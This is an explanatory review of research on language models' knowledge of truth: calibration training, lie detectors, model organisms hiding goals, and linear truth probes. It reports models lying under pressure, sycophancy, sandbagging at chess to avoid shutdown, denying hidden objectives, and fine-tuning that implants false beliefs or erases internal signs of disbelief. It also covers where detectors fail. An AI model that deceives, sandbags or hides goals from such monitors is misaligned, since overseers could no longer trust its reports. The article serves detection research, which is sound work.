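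In a further experiment, the researchers skipped the step that used the answer key and trained the model to report its raw consistency instead. Calibration was much worse (by 0.27 on average), but the AUROC was practically the same. The ground-truth labels had taught the model what numbers to state, while its improved ranking came from its own consistency, which could already be measured by sampling ten answers. The method therefore elicits existing information without repeated sampling, but it will miss errors that the model makes consistently.

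What the models learned was also specific to the form of the question. Steyvers and colleagues tried a second task, in which the model is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons did not improve the stated confidences, and training on stated confidences did not improve the comparisons. If a model had learned to use a general sense of what it knows, one would expect training on one task to improve the other. Training on both raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for stated confidence by another 0.03 on the new subjects. For Llama, however, training on both made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

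### Documents that carry a warning

A truth label can also be part of an ordinary document, such as a notice at the top stating that the contents are false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested such notices on synthetic documents written to implant false beliefs in a model. One version stated that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could understand the notices, since they easily identified the documents as false when asked about their trustworthiness.

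The loss function may explain why a warning can fail. In the basic recipe, the loss depends only on the verdict, but when a model trains on a whole document, the loss normally covers every token, including the words of the false claim. Training therefore makes those words more probable given the preceding text, which includes the warning. The loss does not require the model to reject the claim in a later conversation without the warning. *Believe It or Not* does not settle whether the models fail to use their understanding of the warning during training, or understand it and absorb the claim anyway. One variation, having the model treat the claim as a role it was playing, did prevent it from adopting the belief.

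A developer who wants a model to reject a rumor should therefore be wary of training it on copies of the rumor marked "false". Putting the verdict after the claim and computing the loss only on the verdict at least avoids training the model to predict the rumor. Plausible rumors are harder to handle, and they are also where a warning would be most useful.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes a related experiment in which researchers trained mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true and on false material usually had nearly identical effects on the models' later behavior. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew made it only slightly dishonest on unrelated matters. This is reassuring for developers whose training data contains errors, but it also suggests that models do not automatically treat falsehood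 as an important feature that false statements share. Developers therefore cannot count on models to learn the distinction from exposure.

### A hard test of transfer: catching lies

Lies are a demanding test of whether a model has learned something general, because they differ so much on the surface. A false statement about a criminal conviction and a deliberately bad chess move share no vocabulary, but in both cases the model has the information to give a better answer. In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues, some of them in a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to recognize this common feature.

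Earlier lie detectors had performed poorly, and one possible reason was that they had trained on artificial lies. The team therefore collected lies that models told of their own accord under pressure. As in MASK, they compared the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. They also challenged the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" to see whether it repeated the falsehood. Across 12 settings and eight model families, this produced about 200,000 labeled examples. The settings included these types:

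| Type | How the researchers provoked it |
|---|---|
| Factual lies | A role, such as publicist, gives the model a reason to deny a known fact (from the MASK benchmark) |
| Roleplay | The model continues a conspiracy essay, or speaks for a drug company about a recall |
| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | A chess model learns that it will be shut down if its rating goes above 1,200 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A star marks the answer to copy, and the model gives some other reason for choosing it |
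| Sycophancy | A user states a wrong opinion and the model agrees with it |
| Self-sycophancy | The prompt presents a message as the model's own, and the model judges it differently |

The first labels were unreliable. In the sycophancy settings, the team had counted a lie whenever the user's opinion changed the model's answer. But adding any hint to a prompt changes some answers at random, and many of these changes have nothing to do with pleasing the user. The team then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie, but the annotator had labeled ten or fewer cases of each type.

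The team chose Gemma 3 models for fine-tuning because they had room to improve. The training followed the basic recipe, with a transcript in place of a statement. The models answered with one token, A for "I lied" or B for "I was truthful". The team trained the detectors on half the types of lie, with about 5,000 examples in each training set, and tested them on the other half.

| Detector | AUROC |
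|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, types of lie in the training data | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, new types of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted with no fine-tuning | 0.98–0.99 |

Some of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to new types of lie, but less than it appears from the table. When prompted, Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the prompt and the type of lie, and the fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompting on new types. Neither more training nor a greater variety of lies helped. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, as one would expect if the model were learning a few surface cues.

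Surface similarity between lies was a better predictor of whether a detector would transfer than the researchers' own categories of lie. A detector trained to spot models denying that they could work with ASCII text also caught sandbagging at chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never caught sandbagging.

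The near-perfect score of Qwen3-235B shows that a transcript often contains enough information to identify a lie. Its score can't be compared directly with Gemma's, because each model judged its own lies and Qwen's may have been easier to spot. In some multi-turn settings, for instance, the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. The team also tried fine-tuning larger models such as Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because these models had little room to improve.

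Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it copies a starred option and then justifies the choice from the content of the question, the part of the computation that writes the justification may have no information about the star. The model would then be making up a reason, much as people do, and training on its reports could not teach it to report something it cannot detect. The team supports this explanation with the finding that models were better at spotting lies in a transcript presented as another model's than at answering "Did you lie?", but notes that a model in the middle of a roleplay may simply be staying in character.

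Another possibility is that many of the labeled lies were reflexes. The team draws on Smith and Chughtai (2025), who examine the obstacles to detecting strategic deception. A stick insect causes false beliefs in birds without planning to. Likewise, a model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the question is worded, without intending to mislead. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognize agreement rather than intentional deception.

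The pressure might also change what the model believes. While a model plays a company spokesman, it may hold the spokesman's view of the recall. Its neutral answer and its answer under pressure would then both be sincere, and the detector would learn to recognize a change of context. This would explain why training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. The possibility is also a problem for MASK and every other test that treats the neutral answer as the model's real belief.

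### Models often recognize their own falsehoods

Other evidence suggests that models have much of the ability to detect lies before they are trained to do so. In November 2025 Anthropic tested several methods on 32 models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest in different ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, asking a model whether its own statement was truthful gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.88, was to apply honesty fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer honestly when a prompt encourages deception, and then ask that model to classify the statements. More elaborate methods, including classifiers on the models' activations, did worse.

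Honesty fine-tuning had a much larger effect on what the models told users. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with additional prompting, even though the training data was unrelated to the test situations. It seems easier to get a model to tell the truth more often than to improve its ability to recognize lies.

All 32 models were artificial cases, so the result may not hold for ordinary products. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used models whose Chinese developers had trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs, but they occasionally give accurate ones, which shows that they have the information. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions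 and built their test from 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They compiled over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a different model verify them.

Researchers asked Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to judge their own censored answers as if another model had written them. Both did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. How the question was asked made a large difference. When asked instead whether it had made inaccurate statements in its last response, the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The scores leave out unclear cases, namely answers on which the researchers' measures of honesty disagreed.

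Honesty fine-tuning again improved the models' answers more than their ability to tell true from false. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model stated 73% of the facts after fine-tuning, up from 26% before. It improved only slightly as a classifier, and Qwen3-32B did not improve at all. The training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. But the honesty of the data may not have been the only cause, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions unrelated to honesty also made the models more truthful. Possibly any further training weakens the censorship.

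Training a model to admit simple errors can also lead it to admit to hidden objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training a model to admit factual errors in its answers to high-school-level questions, using 385 questions and, according to the November highlights, 770 training examples. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective for a complex task and questioned it afterwards. The model still pursued the objective but admitted to it when asked, and the F1 score for detection rose from 0 to 0.98. (F1 combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of real cases caught, and has a maximum of 1.)

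This looks like the broad transfer that Hopkins and colleagues did not find. The difference may be that the model in *Spilling the Beans* already had its instructions and only had to report them. An F1 score of 0 means the untrained model never correctly admitted to an objective, which can happen even if its internal scores separate the two cases perfectly. The training may therefore have moved the threshold for confessing to a suitable level without improving discrimination. False confessions would have lowered the F1 score, so the training did not just teach the model to confess to everything.

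### Hidden beliefs that come from training

A lie detector would be most valuable for a model that has acquired a goal in training and conceals it. No prompt would then reveal the lie. Researchers study this with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. But a model that has learned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the falsehood, or produce the sentence as a reflex.

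Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of published model organisms for the UK AI Security Institute and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own. One set was trained to believe that the user is female (or male) and to deny knowing it. The researchers kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in unrelated tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of the two base models used the intended gender in 78% of these tests, and the older one in 60%.

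Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe, named after the research group behind it, reads the model's activations during the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them at the "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether it lied. The third detector is based on changes in how the model answers 50 unrelated questions. The table compares median results for lies the model was prompted to tell with those for lies that came from training.

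| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop is severe, but part of it comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had set so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses would be flagged as lies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its AUROC is 0.75, so a well-placed threshold would raise balanced accuracy to about 0.68 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC and already reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in the threshold code of the study that introduced the Apollo probe. Correcting it reduced the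 share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.

The researchers gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt to test whether training itself makes lies harder to detect. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a good balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted models, so they had trouble with this sort of secret however the model acquired it. A fourth detector, a separate model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but this overstates its performance because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

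Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of a simpler kind, in which the text itself shows whether the model's last reply is false. Half of the transcripts in their dataset contain a falsehood. In many of them, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so the word "Yes" alone does not identify a lie.

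For each model organism, they compared denials of its actual goal with denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that hides its mathematical ability. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, because the questions differed and the team kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag.

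Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a much simpler score worked about as well as one of their best probes. They computed it from the model's probabilities of replying "No" and "Yes" to the question "Did you respond truthfully?". Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model can therefore deny a goal in words while its probabilities can still be used to distinguish that denial from an honest one, although a user who reads only the answer would not see the difference.

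### Are the labels or the methods at fault?

Wrong labels limit how good any detector can look. Suppose a share ε of the items labeled as lies and the same share of those labeled as truths are mislabeled at random, and a perfect detector ranks one item from each group. With probability (1 − ε)², both labels are right and the detector's ranking agrees with them. With probability 2ε(1 − ε), exactly one label is wrong, so both items are really of the same kind and the ranking is a coin toss. If both are wrong, the ranking disagrees with the labels. The measured AUROC is therefore

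(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

Random labelling errors don't convincingly explain why the detectors trained by Hopkins and colleagues scored close to 0.75 on new types of lie. A perfect detector would score 0.75 if a quarter of the labels were wrong. But their detectors scored 0.95 on the types in the training data, so at most about 5% of those labels could be randomly wrong. The labels for every type came from the same process, so the error rate for new types is probably similar.

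Systematic labelling errors fit the results better. If most of the "lies" in a sycophancy setting are cases of a model changing its mind, a detector can learn to spot them accurately without learning to detect lying. It would score well in that setting and poorly everywhere else. The team's relabelling removed some of these cases, but a judge that sees only transcripts and test records cannot establish what a model believed.

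Hollinsworth and colleagues report two more cases in which a detector seemed to fail but the label may have been wrong. The mathematics model's denials were hard to detect, but the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior. Without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal. Another model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but not to free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers and only 2% of its denials to free users. The denials to free users are lies only if the model "has" the goal when it isn't acting on it.

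Methods also matter. A better-placed threshold would help the Apollo probe without any new labels, and asking about "another model" would help Qwen3-VL-8B. Most importantly, it should be clear what makes each training example false. *Telling FIBS* estimates that fewer than 1% of its transcripts are mislabeled, and probes trained on those clear cases also worked on hidden goals that no transcript reveals. Hopkins and colleagues trained on more realistic lies with much less certain labels, and their detectors mostly learned to recognize the settings. Label quality is a likely cause of the difference, but this isn't established, because the two teams also used different models and different kinds of detectors.

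Better labels also have a limit, because researchers need evidence of what a model organism believes to confirm that it is lying, and finding that evidence is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore build tests only from models that reveal the belief somewhere, whether in their written reasoning or in a French verb. No one has measured how well any detector would work on a model that never reveals it.

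## Can true and false be separated using a model's internal activations?

To build a truth probe, researchers run a language model on labeled statements, record some of the numbers it computes along the way, and train a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether each statement is true. This leaves the language model unchanged. Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, as they were in the study by Ahmad and colleagues. What they detect is less clear, because a classifier that separates true statements about cities from false ones may rely on something that correlates with truth only in statements about cities.

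### What a probe reads

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by adding numbers computed from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers often use the list at the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They also have to choose a layer, and this choice matters a great deal.

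A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression:

P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

Here *h* is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training statements, *w* is the list of weights, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as fine-tuning on labeled statements, but adjusts only *w*. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers call it a "truth direction".

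The other standard probe simply subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false), and P(true) = σ(θ · (*h* − μ))

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first and falsehood subtracts 1 from it, while the statement's topic either adds 3 to both or subtracts 3 from both. Two true statements then have activations (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and two false ones have (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves the activations. But its scores are 8 and −4 for the true statements and 4 and −8 for the false ones, so the AUROC is only 0.75. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the topic and separate the statements perfectly, but this direction also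 involves the second number, which truth does not affect.

So a classifier can be more accurate without showing more accurately how the model encodes truth. Multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together within each class, similarly corrects for the topic. This correction works best when the test statements resemble the training statements.

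### The search for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that predicting text well requires some information about truth. The sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while the correct version is more likely to be followed by a discussion of other planets. A model that encodes whether the last statement was true can therefore predict the next words better.

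*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced this effect in a one-layer model. In its training data, true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then over a longer period developed a linear separation between true and false, which improved its predictions. This is one way such a direction can arise, but large models may acquire theirs differently.

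Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested the classifier on topics it had not seen in training. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. Prompting OPT with a few labeled examples to classify the statements itself also gave 54%. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model may "know" that a statement it has just generated is false.

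The evidence for that conclusion was weaker than the headline figures suggest. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because it called too many sentences true. Raising the threshold for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked whether the same sentences were true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the stronger claim that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along a line. They used simple templated statements about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, plus negated versions of the city and vocabulary statements. To locate the relevant information in LLaMA 2, they ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved the activations. They then ran it on "The city of Chicago is in Canada"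 and swapped in the saved activations, one token and layer at a time, to see which swaps pushed the model's output towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so they trained their probes on activations from there.

In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified over 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly. Plausibility cannot fully explain the probes' accuracy. Among the negated statements, false ones tend to be more probable than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely nonfactual text did worse than chance on these negated statements.

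Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In the table, 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled altered false statements as true as confidently as it did real true statements, or the reverse. The first two probes were trained on statements about cities and their negations, and all three were tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

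| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

For the smaller model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although the two classified about equally well. A direction from text that was neither true nor false (bottom row) also moved the verdicts, so a large effect does not prove that a direction encodes truth. This may be partly because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such simple statements.

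### One direction or many?

A probe trained on one kind of statement often fails on other kinds, though it should work on all of them if the model has a single truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann found early on that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026) traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

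From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that form. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This would happen if the probes had learned whether the city and the country belong together, the same confusion that Laubrock saw in a base model's verdicts.

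The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7 and roughly equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction that ignores negation had the larger share. An earlier study that examined only layer 12 concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, but it now seems to have captured one point in a transition across layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the largest model they separated in the same direction.

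Negation is therefore weak evidence against a general truth direction, as long as researchers probe a late enough layer. Tasks that need several steps are stronger evidence against one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic (37 + 15 = 52) | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
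| Counting among five cities | The same task | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

The counting statements have the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. With only two cities, the model can check each one without counting, which may be why the probe did not transfer to longer lists. A probe trained on activations from the five-city task reached 0.82, so those activations did contain usable information. True and false arithmetic equations were harder to separate. The model may not have worked out the answers, in which case no probe could find them. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers, so the arithmetic result could reflect this lack of ability instead of a separate truth direction.

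Probes trained on plain statements often did much worse when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, but asking the question improved transfer from one-step arithmetic to facts about cities from 0.96 to 1.00. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on corrupted versions of the original statements and, according to Poulis and colleagues, also found the probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

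### Five types of truth and two types of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that both sides of the dispute could be right. Under this hypothesis, a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain would pick up a mixture of them.

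Their test used five types of truth: truth by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and common moral judgments. Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. In the sycophancy set, Llama 3.3 70B first answered a science or mathematics question without any hint. It then answered the question again after being given a biography of a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the response counted as a lie.

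In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement therefore complied with the request, and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
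| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as good as the best single-domain probe |

Probes for ordinary truth transferred well between the five types but were nearly useless on both kinds of lie. A single probe trained on all the domains together worked on every domain tested. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists, even though training on a single domain doesn't recover it.

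"Truth direction" is a rather loose name for this joint probe. It has to give the honest score to false statements under the dishonest-person prompt and to true statements elsewhere. A probe that measured only literal truth would get one of these cases backwards, so the joint probe must also depend on the prompt's instructions.

The sycophancy result has another possible explanation, which also came up in the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues. The supposed expert may have persuaded the model, in which case its new answer is not a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was initially confident or correct, a pattern that persuasion could also produce. Probe results were similar when the data were restricted to confident answers or to questions the model had first answered correctly. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a confident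 model can also be persuaded.

### Why failed transfer proves little

A probe trained on one domain can fail in another even when a single number in the activations separates true from false perfectly in both. Suppose one number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every domain. A second number is 3 for true statements about cities and −3 for false ones, but in other domains it varies at random around zero with a standard deviation of 3. A difference-of-means probe trained on cities gives the two numbers weights of 2 and 6. In another domain, its average score is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, but the second number adds noise with a standard deviation of 18. If the noise follows a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

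Conversely, a probe trained jointly on several domains can do well even if it has found nothing the domains have in common. Suppose one number in the activations tracks truth only for cities, another only for arithmetic, and each stays at zero in the other domain. A probe that adds the two numbers gets both domains right. Ying and colleagues mention such a combination as a possible explanation of their own general direction. Testing a probe on a domain absent from its training data is a fairer test of generality. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably to new tasks.

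Researchers have also compared the directions themselves, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. An earlier study found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles and concluded that they were separate. But the activations in Ying and colleagues' data have 8,192 dimensions and vary appreciably in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can therefore agree in the dimensions that affect their scores and still have a cosine similarity near 0 because their weights differ in the other dimensions.

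Their alternative takes the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations into account:

similarity of *w*₁ and *w*₂ = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / (√(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁) √(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂))

This similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test statements. It accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUROC of transferred probes (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising given that a probe will do well in a new domain if its scores agree with those of a probe trained there. Calculating the similarity requires a probe for the new domain, and therefore labels. Developers can use it to explain why a probe failed on sycophancy, but not to predict failure on a kind of lie for which they have no examples.

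The best evidence that truth directions range from general to domain-specific comes from removing them. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the domains. After removing these and the directions that several domains shared, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others. Speaking of "the" truth direction is therefore misleading, since several directions at right angles to one another classify every domain well.

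### The effect of post-training, and the limits of steering

Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies are closer to other falsehoods in the activations of base models than in those of post-trained models. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. For the Qwen models, this difference appeared only when they penalized large probe weights more strongly, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

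They suggest that this change may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. That is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the change and the sycophancy occur together. Whatever the cause, a probe trained on plain facts works worse on sycophancy in post-trained models than in base models, where it was already not very good. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because post-trained models are the kind people actually use.

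A direction that classifies well may not be useful for changing a model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by an average of 0.05, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

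The general direction may have failed because it combines factual truth with information about sycophancy, which is irrelevant in a quiz. Or it may be only a sum of specific directions, and the model doesn't use the sum. Both explanations are compatible with the much larger effects that Marks and Tegmark measured, because those were changes in the model's verdict on a statement in the prompt, not in its answer to a question. The effects here were small, mostly strengthening correct answers that the model already favored and rarely turning a wrong answer into a right one.

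### Are probes just reading the wording?

Activations contain information about the words in a sentence, so a probe might learn that certain words go with true statements. In October 2026 Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far wording alone could account for several well-known probe results, including those of Marks and Tegmark. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from each statement, without any activations from a language model. The accuracy of such a classifier is a floor that a probe has to beat:

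share of the possible improvement = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor was near chance for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but between 0.97 and 0.99 for number comparisons. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, whatever number comes next, so a classifier can do well without comparing the numbers. Near-perfect probe accuracy on the number comparisons is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

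The results were very different when the training and test statements came from different datasets. When both were trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes scored 0.97, which is 94% of the possible improvement by the formula. When both were trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated vocabulary, the wording classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Number words contain no information about Spanish, so the probes must have used information the model had computed about the statements' meaning.

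Garg's results answer the objection for those transfers but don't cover the five truth types, where wording might matter more. Ying and colleagues had a language model write true claims and then turn them into false ones, in some cases by adding "not" or "no". A negation is therefore a clue that a claim is false, whereas in TruthfulQA it is a clue that an answer is true. The clue would carry over between four of the five types, because the researchers built them the same way. It would not help with the moral judgments, which use the fixed answers "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong", yet probes transferred well there too. Wording alone is thus unlikely to explain the whole result, but a floor would show how much it contributes.

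### How fine-tuning can create or erase the signal

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a probe trained on one version of a model is risky to keep using after the model is trained further, because fine-tuning can change the model's activations as well as its answers.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026), Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, then trained one copy on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. Before this training, the best linear probes separated the correct examples from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, probes comparing the two copies reached at least 0.9997, in most cases within the first three layers.

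This clean separation may not reflect dishonesty, because the probe compared activations from two different copies of a model and could succeed by recognizing which copy they came from. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could also tell these apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these copies was nearly at right angles to the "honesty" direction, which suggests that the two signals are largely distinct. However, this comparison used ordinary cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues found can hide real agreement between probes.

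When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depended heavily on the original phrasing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe scored above 0.99 for four of the models on a different set of exam questions, whose wording was also new. At the very least, a near-perfect AUROC after fine-tuning is not evidence that a model encodes the right answer and is suppressing it, since the incorrect copies had only been trained to give incorrect answers.

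Fine-tuning can also remove an internal sign that something is false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They had language models write thousands of false facts, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and documents, such as articles, that treated each one as true. They then fine-tuned the model to predict each document from a prompt with the matching fact in the tag.

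After training on 10,000 facts, Qwen3-8B also acted on false facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the share of responses that did so without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86. To look for disbelief that the model did not express, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect". In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the fine-tuned model, it produced about as few as a true fact did.

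The training mainly changed how the model treated statements inside the tag. The model could still separate real people and places from fictional ones, and the reading fell less for false statements outside the tag than for those inside it. A truth probe might therefore pass its usual tests after such training and still miss the false statements inside the tag.

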